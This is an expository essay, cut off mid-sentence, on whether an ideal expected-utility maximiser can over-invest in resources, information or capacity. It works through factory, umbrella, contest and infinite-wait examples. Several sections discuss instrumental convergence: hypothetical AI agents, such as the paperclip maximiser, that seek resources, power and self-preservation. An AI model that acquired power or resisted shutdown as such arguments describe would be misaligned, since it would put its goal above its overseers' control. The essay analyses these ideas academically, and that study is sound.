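# What "over-investment" can mean for an ideal expected-utility maximiser

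## The claim and the decision theory behind it

An expected-utility maximiser scores each plan by the value of its possible results, weighted by their probability, and takes the plan with the highest score. Philosophers use the model to describe how people ought to choose, economists have used it to predict how people do choose, and writers on the risks of artificial intelligence use it to reason about how very capable machines might act. A familiar claim is that a coherent agent, whose choices all fit a single utility function and a single set of probabilities, never over-invests in means. On this view, it gathers money, tools, information or skill only as far as they serve its goal.

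The claim responds to the worry that an agent that needs tools for its goal might accumulate them at the goal's expense. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes a machine-learning agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. In an environment full of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives a much more extreme example, in which an agent that wants to make paperclips first decides to eliminate every possible obstacle. It would have to list all the obstacles and then all the ways of removing each one, and it would never finish.

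Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the plainest version of the reply. Its example is the paperclip maximiser, an agent whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The agent will look as if it wants resources because it follows the policy that it expects to yield the most paperclips. Its utility function needs no separate term for resources, and adding one would be counterproductive, since the agent might then keep its steel instead of bending it into paperclips. The agent also wouldn't necessarily tear apart a working paperclip factory for materials before the factory had made all the paperclips it was going to make.

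### Expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* sets up a decision with three ingredients. Outcomes are the things an agent cares about for their own sake. States are facts outside the agent's control that affect the outcome, and acts are what the agent can do. The expected utility of an act $A$ is

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o \in O} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

where $O$ is the set of outcomes, $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent does $A$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome.

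For example, someone going for a long walk can carry an umbrella or leave it at home. The probability of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but encumbered has utility 5 whatever the weather, getting wet has utility 0, and walking dry with free hands has utility 10. Carrying the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the maximiser takes the umbrella.

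The 0.6 is a credence, the probability that the agent itself assigns to a state of the world. The formula also works with objective chances, or with the probabilities that the evidence warrants. On the usual modern reading, utilities represent the agent's preferences, and the sizes of the gaps between utilities matter as well as their order.

An agent that invests first acquires a thing and later uses it, so it has to choose between plans rather than single acts. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, models this with a decision tree in which a strategy fixes what the agent will do at every point where it has a choice. The value of reaching a position in the tree is the expected utility of the best strategy still open from there. A tool is therefore worth whatever the best use of it adds, which is nothing if no good plan would use it. The agent also ranks positions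 without regard to its own past choices, so having already spent heavily on tools gives it no reason to buy more.

### Means and ends

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* separates ends from means by giving them different data types. Outcomes have utilities, actions have expected utilities, and a function maps each action to the probabilities of its outcomes. In Yudkowsky's example, a sister has pneumonia, and the utility is 1 if she lives and 0 if she dies. Her chance of living is 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without it, so these are also the expected utilities of giving and withholding the drug. Penicillin itself has no utility. An agent that came to believe penicillin caused pneumonia would stop wanting to give it, even though its utility function had not changed.

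In this bare version, the essay points out, instrumental values disappear because actions lead directly to outcomes. They return when the planner represents chains of causes and notices that an intermediate state, such as sitting in the car, tends to lead to a wanted outcome however the agent reaches it. Aiming for that state first then saves effort. Yudkowsky regards this as a computational shortcut that an agent should drop wherever the regularity fails. Someone who wants to drive to the supermarket for chocolate wants to be inside the car, but won't rip the door off with a steam shovel to get in or spend all day opening car doors. If they hear on the radio that the supermarket has run out of chocolate, they no longer have that reason to get in the car.

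Instrumental capacity here means anything an agent values only for what it helps to achieve, such as resources, tools, information or skill. According to Arbital, natural selection gave humans curiosity as a drive in its own right, whereas a pure paperclip maximiser would calculate each fact's value in paperclips. A curious person values knowledge partly as an end, so an evening spent learning useless facts is to that extent not an investment in instrumental capacity.

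### What "ideal" assumes

An ideal expected-utility maximiser always chooses the available plan with the highest expected utility, given its own utility function and credences. Its reasoning has no limits and uses no resources. This definition rules out several ordinary causes of over-investment.

People sometimes over-invest by mistake, as when they keep saving or studying out of habit after it has stopped being useful. An ideal agent doesn't make this mistake. Real planners can also over-invest because they have limited capacity to think. The number of possible sequences of acts grows exponentially with their length, so no real planner can examine them all, which is why Yudkowsky offers his decision system only as a mathematical sketch. Real planners rely instead on rules of thumb such as "more money is better", which can outlive their usefulness. An ideal agent doesn't need such rules.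 Much of the trouble in the obstacle-listing case also comes from limited capacity to think, since an agent with finite time can't work through the whole list. But a maximiser doesn't have to remove every obstacle before it starts making paperclips. It removes an obstacle only when doing so is part of the best plan.

Finally, Tarsney rules out changing goals by making the standard assumption that agents are certain that their utilities will not change and that they will keep maximising expected utility in later choices. Without this assumption, saving can go wrong. For example, a person might save for ten years to build a boat but lose interest in sailing by then.

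An "ideal" agent need not be well informed or good. Its credences may be far from the truth, and its goal may be worthless in anyone else's view. Bostrom (2012) stresses the point about goals in *The Superintelligent Will*. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, including only calculating the decimals of pi.

The definition also doesn't settle whether any actual machine resembles such an agent. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Bales examines an argument that advanced AI systems will behave as if they maximise expected utility. One version of the argument is that agents who depart from the model are exposed to sure losses, and that training or competition would weed out this vulnerability. Tarsney assumes the model but is sceptical of that argument for it. The claim about over-investment is only that if an agent is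 an ideal maximiser, it does not over-invest.

### Why many goals favour acquiring capacity

The worry about accumulated tools has force because agents with very different goals have reason to want the same tools. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have "drives" to acquire resources and use them efficiently, meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. His *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes a robot whose only goal is to win chess games against good players. It needs computers to run its algorithms and would benefit from money for chess books and tutors, so it acquires an interest in both. Bostrom generalised the point as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals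 in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes self-preservation, better technology and more resources.

Part of this has a simple mathematical form, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes out. Let $\Pi_1$ be the set of policies an agent can follow now and $\Pi_2$ a larger set that contains all of them. If the old policies keep their values and remain available at no extra cost, then

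$$\sup_{\pi \in \Pi_2} V(\pi) \;\ge\; \sup_{\pi \in \Pi_1} V(\pi)$$

where $V(\pi)$ is the expected value of following policy $\pi$, and "sup" stands for the highest value that policies in the set reach or approach. Options that cost nothing never make the agent's prospects worse.

But as the same work notes, real acquisition takes time, changes the surroundings and can provoke other people, and the inequality doesn't account for any of these effects. Tarsney similarly concedes that most if not all choices involve trade-offs, so an agent will rarely face one option that offers everything another does and more.

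Convergence therefore implies what an agent will tend to acquire, but not how much. In one of Bostrom's examples, an agent with reliable expert advice may need little intelligence or knowledge itself, and may prefer to have less if they take substantial resources to acquire or maintain. He also cites the sea squirt larva, which digests part of its brain after attaching itself to a suitable rock. Yet in another of his examples, an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources without limit to recheck its count, as long as no alternative had a higher expected utility. According to Arbital, an agent will use every joule it can get if, for every plan, there is another that uses one more joule and has a higher expected utility. Whether an agent meets that condition depends on its goal and circumstances.

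Omohundro's resource balance principle comes closer to a stopping rule. Under this principle, an agent should divide its resources so that the last unit given to each subsystem adds the same amount to expected utility. This determines the proportions only once the agent's utilities and credences are specified.

This gap matters to the wider dispute about AI risk. Thorstad argues that even if many agents would pursue power, we cannot infer how much of it they would pursue. As an example, he says he hopes to be paid every month but would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to test the convergence thesis itself. He finds that agents with randomly chosen desires lean towards certain kinds of choice, including those that leave less to chance and those that preserve their present desires. According to Tarsney, however, Gallow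 does not count power-seeking among the convergent goals.

### Four things a verdict depends on

To call an investment excessive is to compare it with a smaller one by some standard. Four things fix the comparison: a utility function, a set of probabilities, a moment of judgement and a set of alternatives. An investment is excessive relative to those four if some smaller investment among the alternatives scores higher. In symbols, let $k(\pi)$ be the amount that plan $\pi$ puts into capacity, $u$ the utility function, $P_t$ the probabilities given the evidence at time $t$, and $A$ the set of alternatives. Then $\pi$ is excessive when there is a plan $\pi'$ in $A$ such that

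$$k(\pi') < k(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad E_{P_t}[u \mid \pi'] > E_{P_t}[u \mid \pi].$$

This way of organising the question draws on standard decision theory, but it is not an established theory of over-investment, and the question could be divided up differently. "Smaller" is clear enough for a sum of money, but much less clear when one plan buys more equipment and less training than another. A plan can also be poor without being excessive, because the better plan may invest more or spend the same amount on different tools.

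The claim that a coherent maximiser never over-invests applies when investment is judged by the agent's own utility and credences, at the moment of choice, against the plans then available to it. By that standard the proof is very short, which is why critics can charge that the claim is true by definition. It is also reasonable to judge investment by other standards. The maker of a machine, for instance, will want to judge it by the purpose it was built for. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) treats AI systems as artefacts whose ends come from outside, through design, training and deployment, and on that view the maker's standard is an obvious one to apply.

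Suppose the walker takes the umbrella and the day stays dry. Carrying it was not excessive given the walker's own utilities and credence at the door, because it had an expected utility of 5, against 4 for leaving it at home. But it was excessive judged by what the walker knows in the evening, because on a dry day carrying the umbrella has a utility of 5 and leaving it at home has a utility of 10.

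The verdict can also differ before anyone knows the weather. A companion whose credence in rain was only 0.3 would have given leaving the umbrella an expected utility of 7, and so would have thought it a burden from the start. With these utilities, leaving it is the better choice whenever the probability of rain is below one half. Different utilities can also reverse the verdict with the credence still at 0.6. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reworks the example with utilities of 4 for dry and encumbered, 2 for wet, and 8 for dry and free. The order of preference is the same, but getting wet is now less bad relative to carrying the umbrella, so leaving it wins by 4.4 to 4.

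Whether an investment is excessive also depends on the alternatives. If we keep the original numbers and add a folding umbrella that weighs half as much, keeps the walker just as dry and has utility 7 in any weather, the full-size umbrella is excessive by comparison, whether or not it rains. An ideal maximiser that had both would have picked the folding one, so such an agent can be judged to have over-invested in this sense only if the judge counts an umbrella the agent did not have.

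## Too much by the agent's own utility and expectations

In its narrowest form, the claim judges a plan by the agent's own standard at the moment of choice. Let $V(\pi)$ be the expected utility of plan $\pi$ by the agent's own utility function and credences, and let $k(\pi)$ again be the amount that the plan puts into capacity. Suppose that $\pi^*$ has the highest expected utility in the set $A$ of available plans. Then

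$$V(\pi') \le V(\pi^*) \quad\text{for every } \pi' \text{ in } A.$$

The inequality holds for every plan in $A$, including any that invest less than $\pi^*$. None of these scores higher than $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is not excessive. The proof never uses $k$, so it also shows that no plan investing more than $\pi^*$ scores higher, which rules out under-investment.

The proof has three premises. First, a best plan must exist. Tarsney ensures this by using finite decision trees, in which an agent has only finitely many ways to settle its choices in advance. Second, the alternatives must be open to the agent. Third, whoever judges the plan must use the agent's own utility function and credences. If any of these premises fails, an ideal maximiser's plan may still be the right size, but the proof doesn't show that it is.

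### Building and producing

A simple production problem makes the claim more concrete. A factory runs for 11 periods and can initially produce 1 unit per period. In each period the agent either produces at the current rate or builds, which yields nothing in that period but raises the rate by 1 for all later ones. The agent wants to produce as many units as possible and knows how the factory works.

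The best plans do all their building first. If an agent produced in one period and built in the next, it could gain a unit by swapping the two, since the production would then run at the higher rate. An agent that builds for $k$ periods and then produces for the remaining $11-k$ makes

$$(1+k)(11-k)$$

units in total.

| Periods spent building | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
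| Total output | 11 | 27 | 35 | 36 | 35 | 27 | 11 | 0 |

Output peaks at 36 units with five periods of building. An agent that built for eight periods would have a much faster factory but produce only 27 units, the same as if it had built for two. If it built for all 11 periods, it would finish with a rate of 12 and no output at all. Building for eight or 11 periods is clearly over-investment by the agent's own standard, and an ideal maximiser avoids it.

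The stopping rule comes from comparing what one more period of building adds with what it gives up. After $k$ periods of building, another one adds a unit to each of the $10-k$ periods that would remain, and it costs the $1+k$ units that the factory could have made in the meantime. Building is worth continuing as long as

$$10-k > 1+k.$$

The fifth period of building adds 6 units and costs 5. The sixth would add 5 and cost 6, so the agent stops.

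This step-by-step rule finds the best plan here because each further period of building is worth less than the one before. It can fail when an investment pays off only once it is complete. Suppose building had no effect until the third period, when the rate jumped from 1 to 6. One period of building would then cut total output from 11 to 10, two would cut it to 9, but three would raise it to 48. An agent following the rule would stop at the first loss and never build, whereas an ideal maximiser compares whole plans and so would build for three periods.

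The right amount of building also depends on how long the factory will run. With 101 periods, the original rule recommends building for 50 periods and then producing 51 units per period for the remaining 51, for a total of 2,601 units. Anyone who watched only the first 50 periods would see an agent expanding its factory and making nothing. Gallow, by contrast, describes an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Developing technology or hoarding resources would only delay the milk, so the right amount of such investment for this agent is zero.

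An agent's investment can look too large when compared with a plan the agent doesn't have, as with the folding umbrella. An engineer might know a building method that raises the rate by 2 per period instead of 1. Two periods of building that way would give a rate of 5 for nine periods, or 45 units. Five periods of building are excessive by that comparison, but they are still the best plan for an agent without access to the method.

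### Waste that costs nothing

If the factory runs for 12 periods, a sixth period of building leaves total output at 42 units, so a maximiser may build for either five periods or six. In Tarsney's model, an agent facing a tie takes one of the tied options. His "random agent", which represents an agent whose goals we don't know, chooses each tied option with equal probability.

Ties can also permit something much more like waste. Suppose the agent could fill a warehouse with tools it knew it would never use, without losing any output. If it cares only about output, filling the warehouse and leaving it empty have the same expected utility, so an ideal maximiser might fill it.

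Most people would call the full warehouse over-investment. The narrow claim holds only because "excessive" here means that a smaller investment would do *better*. If it meant that a smaller one would do at least equally well, an ideal maximiser could over-invest, although the extra investment would never set back its own goal. A rule that the agent must choose the smallest of its best plans would exclude the warehouse, but maximising expected utility does not require that rule.

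In practice, even the smallest downside breaks the tie. If each tool reduced output by a millionth of a unit, the agent would take none of them. But the downside has to matter to the agent, and taking tools that other people badly need has no downside for an agent that cares only about its own output. Gallow makes a related point about very intelligent machines. A downside is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes that such machines could acquire resources with little downside is already assuming something about their desires.

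### A modest goal pursued to near-certainty

An agent with a limited goal might seem to have little use for extra capacity once it has probably succeeded. Consider an agent with a single job, which has utility 1 if the job is done correctly and 0 otherwise. At the start there is a 0.1 chance that the job is wrong. Each check finds and repairs enough mistakes to halve the remaining chance of failure, and it costs 0.001 in utility. After $n$ checks, the agent's expected utility is

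$$V(n) = 1 - \frac{0.1}{2^n} - 0.001n.$$

The agent should make six checks. The sixth reduces the chance of failure by about 0.0016, which is more than the utility lost by making the check. The seventh would reduce it by only about 0.0008, which is less than that loss. Six checks raise expected utility from 0.9 to about 0.992. If the agent made a hundred, the utility lost to checking would cancel the entire gain and leave the agent very slightly worse off than if it had made none.

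The utility lost per check limits how much the agent checks; the small size of the job does not. If each check reduced its utility by a millionth instead of a thousandth, the agent would make 16 checks instead of 6, but the total utility lost to checking would fall from 0.006 to 0.000016. So an agent can check a great deal without giving up much of what it values, and an observer who only counted the checks could badly misjudge how much it had sacrificed.

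If checks are free, each one brings expected utility closer to 1 without reaching it, so one more is always better. No finite number of checks is excessive, since making fewer would be worse, but none is best either. The proof doesn't apply here because its first premise fails. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) finds the same pressure among buyers who can inspect information before paying for it. Because they can always decline to buy, they will want to inspect more and more if inspection has no transaction costs. Bostrom's agent that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips is in the same position if recounting is free.

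### Good's theorem

Checking is one way to invest in information, and there is a well-known theorem about when information is worth having. The theorem needs more proof than the narrow claim because it compares two situations, choosing now and learning something before choosing.

The statistician I. J. Good published the theorem in 1967, in a three-page note answering a question from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Ayer asked why the probability based on more evidence is the better guide. Someone betting on a horse called Eclipse, for example, would rather rely on everything they know about the race than only on the fact that the champion jockey will ride Eclipse. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) sets out Good's proof and traces its forerunners, including an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

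Good's answer was that a coherent agent expects to choose at least as well after a costless observation as before it. Suppose the agent must choose one of several acts $A_j$. Their utilities depend on which of several hypotheses $H_i$ is true, and $u_{ij}$ is the utility of act $A_j$ if $H_i$ is true. Before choosing, the agent can make an observation with possible results $E_k$. For each result and each act, define

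$$g(k,j) = \sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E_k \mid H_i)\,u_{ij}.$$

This is the part of the act's expected utility that comes from cases in which the observation has result $E_k$. Adding up these parts over all the results gives the act's full expected utility. An agent that chooses now must pick one act for all the results together, so the best it can expect is $\max_j \sum_k g(k,j)$. An agent that observes first can pick the best act for each result separately, and it expects $\sum_k \max_j g(k,j)$. The theorem is the inequality

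$$\sum_k \max_j g(k,j) \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k g(k,j).$$

It holds because an informed agent can always ignore what it has learned, so for each result its best act contributes at least as much to expected utility as the act it would have chosen without looking. The two sides are equal if a single act is best whatever the result, as *Held-out evidence resolves follow-up measurement decisions in biological screens* (2026) notes in its own version of the theorem. Otherwise the agent expects to gain from looking.

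*I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011) gives an example with a stock and a bond. The bond has utility 1 in any case. The stock has utility 3 in a good state, which has probability 2/3, and −4 in a bad one, so its expected utility is 2/3 and an uninformed agent buys the bond. If the agent could learn the state first, it would buy the stock in the good state and the bond in the bad one, which has an expected utility of

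$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 3 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 1 = \tfrac{7}{3}.$$

Learning the true state before choosing would therefore raise the agent's expected utility by 7/3 − 1 = 4/3. This increase is the expected value of perfect information, and it is the most the agent should pay for the information, measured in utility. If the agent paid 2, its expected utility would be 1/3, compared with 1 if it bought the bond without the information.

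Less reliable information is worth less. With the same numbers, a tip that is right 80 per cent of the time in either state is worth about 0.73. If the tip is right only 55 per cent of the time, the bond remains the better choice whatever the tip is, so the tip is worth nothing. The agent would learn something about the stock but would be overpaying at any price.

### When free information does harm

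One condition of Good's theorem, besides the absence of costs, is that an observation leaves the relevant facts and the available acts unchanged. Skyrms illustrates this condition in *The Value of Knowledge* with a scene from an Abbott and Costello film. Costello has to keep a match dry until the crucial moment, and Abbott keeps asking whether it is still dry. The last time, Costello says he is sure it is, because he lit it a little while ago. Lighting the match gave him accurate information but destroyed the match.

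The agent must also expect to use the information properly. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who believes a captor is about to insert a worm into their brain that will make them draw the opposite conclusion from any evidence. He also imagines a compulsive loser who learns correctly from the evidence and then always picks the worst act. Neither should expect to benefit from an experiment.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) lists the theorem's conditions. The information must be free, the agent's acts must not alter the probabilities of the states, and its choices must be consistent over time. Its starting probabilities must add up to one, and the ordinary rules of addition must hold for them even over infinitely many possibilities. The theorem can fail if any of these conditions fails. Information can also make people worse off when others respond to their having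 it.

Some of the counterexamples are ordinary. In one from Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, someone would rather read a crime novel than a biography, but could first read a summary that reveals the villain. The summary would spoil the novel and make them prefer the biography, so it makes sense to leave the summary unread. In another of Schwarz's cases, a psychologist predicts which of two boxes a person will choose if they have no evidence about the boxes, and puts a dollar in that box. If the person simply chooses, they can expect to get the dollar. But someone else offers them a note that names the right box and is 90 per cent reliable. If they read it, they will follow it, and can then expect only 90 cents.

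Schwarz concludes that Good's theorem, as usually stated, is false. Skyrms treats the conditions as assumptions that the theorem needs but Good left unstated. The narrow claim holds on either view, because a person who leaves the note unread is choosing the better of two available plans.

The theorem also depends on which decision theory the agent follows. Evidential decision theory ranks acts by how good it would be to learn that one had chosen them, so an act can look worse merely because it is a sign of something bad. Skyrms shows that the theorem fails for agents who follow this theory, and Gallow constructs a case in which such an agent gives up a lot to avoid learning something.

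Gallow's agent wants only paperclips. At the second of two stages, it can give up one paperclip or keep it. A predictor that is never wrong has already given it 100 paperclips if it was going to give one up, and none otherwise. At the first stage, the agent can hand over 90 paperclips to avoid being told the prediction. If it knew the prediction, it would see no reason to give up a paperclip, so it would keep it and gain nothing. If it stays ignorant, it will give one up, because doing so is a sign that it has received the 100. After subtracting the 90 it handed over, it gains nine.

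According to the orthodox view of choice over time, the agent should work out what it will do later and treat that as fixed, so it should pay the 90 paperclips. On the rival view, resolute choice, it should pick the best plan at the start and stick to it. A resolute agent would refuse to pay the 90, learn the prediction, give up one paperclip anyway and finish with 99. If the agent could have carried out that plan, 90 paperclips was far too much to pay. But finishing with nine paperclips was the best it could do if it was bound to change its mind once it knew the prediction.

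### Free options and costly ones

Tarsney treats information as a case of the familiar principle that extra options do no harm if the agent gives up nothing to get them. He describes each position an agent could be in by its attainable lotteries, which are all the probability distributions over final outcomes that the agent could bring about from there. A position that has all of another's lotteries and some more is strictly better for some maximisers and worse for none.

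Free information fits this pattern. An agent that observes first can still get any lottery it could have had without observing, by acting the same way whatever it sees. It can also make its act depend on what it sees, which may give it lotteries it couldn't get before. So, under the idealisation that observing changes nothing else, learning never shrinks the set of lotteries it can get.

Tarsney proves a stronger result for capacity that expands the set in every direction, as extra money, energy or computing power might. Every agent that isn't completely indifferent between outcomes then strictly prefers the larger set. He concedes that treating resources this way is a considerable idealisation.

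Gallow thinks results of this kind are too easy to obtain. If power means being able to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, then having more of it is never bad, but the same is true of birthday candles that one can have without giving anything up. Tarsney answers that his results also have implications for choices where gaining power does require giving something up. An agent that strictly prefers the more powerful position will accept at least some risk to get there.

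That reply is correct, but it leaves the size of the risk entirely open. Suppose an agent can settle for a weaker position worth $v$, or try for a stronger one worth $w$, with a probability $p$ of ending up with a bad outcome worth $b$ instead. The gamble has the higher expected utility only if

$$p < \frac{w-v}{w-b}.$$

If an agent values the stronger position at 0.8, the weaker one at 0.7 and the bad outcome at 0, it should accept up to a 1 in 8 risk of the bad outcome to get the stronger position. An agent that values the weaker position at 0.79 instead should accept a risk of only up to 1 in 80. Both agents want more power, but the second should reject almost any serious risk to get it.

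Good, too, wrote that his theorem justifies making an observation and using it "provided that the cost is negligible". *Held-out evidence resolves follow-up measurement decisions in biological screens* points out that the net value of a single measurement can be negative once its cost is subtracted. Tarsney accepts that information is almost never literally free.

Gallow separates the value of having something from the value of pursuing it. He observes that being a billionaire might well help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take to secure it. The same distinction applies to the factory. A rate of 7 is better than a rate of 6 if the agent gives up nothing to get it. But an agent that has already built for five periods has to give up a period of production to reach 7, which reduces the most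 it can make from 36 units to 35.

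## When rivals respond, and when no plan is best

A factory owner with no competitors and a known closing date can compare all the plans and choose the best. If there are competitors, the return on an investment also depends on what they do. If there is no closing date, the owner may face an endless series of plans, each better than the last, with no best one.

### Spending to win a contest

The economist Gordon Tullock studied contests in which people spend resources to win a prize, such as a monopoly, and don't get their money back if they lose. In the simplest version, two players compete for a prize worth 100, and each player's chance of winning is its share of the total spending. A player that spends $x$ against a rival's $y$ expects to gain

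$$\frac{100x}{x+y} - x.$$

Assume that each player cares only about its own expected gain. If its rival spends $y$, where $y$ is above 0 and below 100, a player's best reply is to spend $10\sqrt{y}-y$. The best reply to 25 is therefore 25. If both players spend 25, neither can do better by changing its own spending alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Each has an even chance of the prize and expects to gain 50 − 25 = 25.

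If the players had spent nothing and tossed a coin for the prize, each would have expected to gain 50. Compared with that joint plan, both over-invest by their own utilities, since together they spend half the value of the prize without changing their chances of winning. But neither over-invests compared with what it could have achieved by changing only its own spending. If one player cut its spending to 10 while the rival stayed at 25, its chance of winning would fall to two in seven and its expected gain to about 18.6.

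Announcing the cut in advance doesn't solve the problem. If a player committed to spending 10 before its rival chose, the rival would cut its own spending only to about 21.6. The first player's expected net gain would also be about 21.6, which is still less than the 25 it would expect without the cut.

An agreement to spend nothing would benefit the players, but each would be tempted to break it. If a rival spends nothing, a player can win the whole prize by spending a tiny amount, so cheating gains almost 50. The agreement can hold if cheating carries an expected penalty of at least 50, such as a fine of 100 with a 50% chance of detection.

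Two countries in an arms race have a similar problem if each wants weapons mainly to be stronger than the other. Each may be buying the best amount for itself given the other's arsenal, even though both would be better off if both had fewer weapons. A treaty with inspections and penalties can make both countries willing to cut back. Until such a treaty is on offer, calling either country's spending excessive means comparing it with an option the country doesn't have.

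### Can maximisers spend more than the prize is worth?

Adding competitors increases the waste. With $n$ players, each spends $100(n-1)/n^2$ in equilibrium, so ten players spend 9 each and expect to gain 1 each. Dickson et al. (2022), in *Rent dissipation in simple Tullock contests*, define rent dissipation as the total cost of competing for a prize relative to the prize's size. In this example, dissipation rises from 50 per cent with two players to 90 per cent with ten.

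Over-dissipation, where the players together spend more than the prize is worth, would be much harder to reconcile with the claim that maximisers never over-invest. Some early writers on contests thought it could happen when small differences in spending have a large effect on who wins. Suppose two players compete for a prize worth 100, and a player who spends $x$ against a rival's $y$ wins with probability $x^R/(x^R+y^R)$. If $R = 3$, setting the gain from the last unit of spending equal to its cost suggests that each player should spend 75, for a total of 150.

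But each player would expect to lose 25 and could avoid that loss by spending nothing. The calculation leaves out this option because it covers only small changes in spending. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993), in *The Solution to the Tullock Rent-Seeking Game When R > 2*, found that when $R$ is greater than 2 there is an equilibrium in which the players choose their spending at random. They also showed that over-dissipation doesn't occur in any Nash equilibrium of the game.

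That result is about expected spending, and in a particular contest the players can still spend more in total than the prize is worth. Suppose two players compete for a prize worth 100, and the higher spender always wins. In equilibrium, each player picks an amount between 0 and 100 uniformly at random. A player that spends $b$ wins with probability $b/100$, so its expected gain is zero whatever $b$ is. Together the players spend 100 on average, and half the time they spend more. According to *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests*, this proportion falls from 0.50 to 0.44 as the number of players rises from two to infinity. A player that stayed out would have done equally well on average, so its spending was not excessive by its own expectations.

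Players with different goals can behave much more wastefully. In *Is it really Overdissipation?*, Leininger contrasts Nash equilibrium with evolutionary stability. Behaviour is evolutionarily stable if it can persist in a population when a few members try something else. With finitely many players who don't randomise, Nash equilibrium rules out spending the whole value of the prize, but evolutionary stability does not. In a small population, a player can get ahead by harming its rivals as well as by doing well itself.

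In the two-player contest, if each player wants to maximise the difference between its own gain and its rival's, both spend 50 and use up the entire prize. That is too much if only money matters, because a player whose rival spends 50 could expect to gain about 8.6 by spending 20.7. But these players care only about the difference, so spending 50 isn't over-investment by their own utility functions.

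### Capacity that deters

Spare capacity can also be worth building because it changes what a rival does, even if nobody ever uses it. In 1977, the economist Michael Spence argued that an established firm might build more capacity than it needs in order to keep competitors out. Suppose a firm earns 100 if it has the market to itself and 40 if a competitor enters. It can build a spare plant for 15. The competitor will stay out if it expects the firm to respond to entry by running the plant and pushing prices so low that the competitor loses money. The firm then earns 85 with the idle plant, compared with 40 without it.

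Without the plant, the competitor would have entered, so the firm could not have earned 100. The idle plant looks like a waste of 15 only if we assume that the competitor would have stayed away in any case.

Avinash Dixit objected in 1980 that the threat may not be credible. Once the competitor has entered, a maximising firm runs the spare plant only if that is its most profitable choice. Suppose running it would reduce the firm's earnings from 40 to 30. A competitor that knows this will enter anyway, and the firm will leave the plant idle and have only 25 after paying for it. A firm that foresaw this would not build the plant. In Dixit's model, the established firm installs only capacity that it later uses.

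Jeremy Bulow, John Geanakoplos and Paul Klemperer showed in 1985 that this conclusion depends on the shape of the demand curve. Dixit had assumed that a firm's revenue from producing an extra unit falls when a competitor produces more, so entry makes the firm want to cut back. With some other demand curves, entry makes it want to expand. If running the spare plant after entry would raise the firm's earnings from 40 to 45, the threat to run it is credible and the plant is worth building.

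The firm might also make the threat credible by contract. If running the plant reduces earnings from 40 to 30, the firm could promise customers a large supply if a competitor entered and agree to pay a penalty of more than 10 if it failed to deliver. Running the plant would then be its best choice after entry. Although the contract only removes an attractive option, the firm gains from signing it because the competitor now stays out. A free option is therefore sure to be harmless only if nobody else reacts to it.

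A deterrent is therefore hard to judge by how much it is used. An idle plant can be an excellent investment if it keeps a competitor out, but a waste of money if it doesn't. Whether it does depends on what the competitor believes and would do.

### Plans that never stop improving

Now suppose the agent has no rivals or deadline, faces no risk, and doesn't mind waiting. It can build for as many periods as it likes and then cash in once, receiving $1+k$ if it has built for $k$ periods. Building for 10 periods yields 11 and building for 11 yields 12, so every plan that stops is worse than one that stops a period later. If the agent never stops building, it receives nothing.

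The philosopher John Pollock described the same problem in 1983 in a puzzle about wine, which Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints. Fine wine usually improves for a while and then goes bad, but EverBetter Wine keeps improving for ever. An immortal owner who always waits for it to improve will never drink it. A charitable trust could be in a similar position if its money grew faster than the famine and poverty it was meant to relieve.

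*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes a case where waiting is painful as well as fruitless. Donald is in Purgatory, and God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. A day in Heaven is as good as a day in Hell is bad, so he accepts. When that day ends, God offers him two more days in Heaven for another day in Hell. He accepts this and every later offer for the same reason, so he spends eternity in Hell, earning days in Heaven that he never enjoys.

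They argue that Donald errs by evaluating each offer without considering which later offers he will accept. A day in Hell is a good investment if he will eventually stop and collect the reward, but a terrible one if he will accept every later offer as well.

The trouble arises because the value of longer and longer finite building plans rises without limit, but the plan of building for ever is worth nothing. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* describes the general pattern as a sequence of apparently sensible choices that converges on a "limit choice" worth far less than the limit of their values.

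### Limits on utility and the effect of risk

An agent can lack a best plan even when its utility is bounded. The agent with free checks had no best plan, although its utility could never exceed 1. Arntzenius and colleagues give a similar example, in which God lets someone choose any finite lifespan. A longer life is always better, so no lifespan is best, even though the utility never rises above a fixed bound.

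The same is true of the builder. Suppose that receiving an amount $y$ has utility $y/(1+y)$, which is always less than 1. Building for eight periods then has a utility of 0.9, and building for 98 has 0.99. One more period is still always better, but the bound limits how much utility the agent gives up by stopping. An agent that stops after 98 periods gives up less than 0.01. If utility is instead the amount received, there is no limit to what it gives up.

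Risk makes more of a difference. Go back to the builder whose utility is the amount it receives, and suppose that in each period of building it has a 10 per cent chance of losing everything. Its expected utility from building for $k$ periods is

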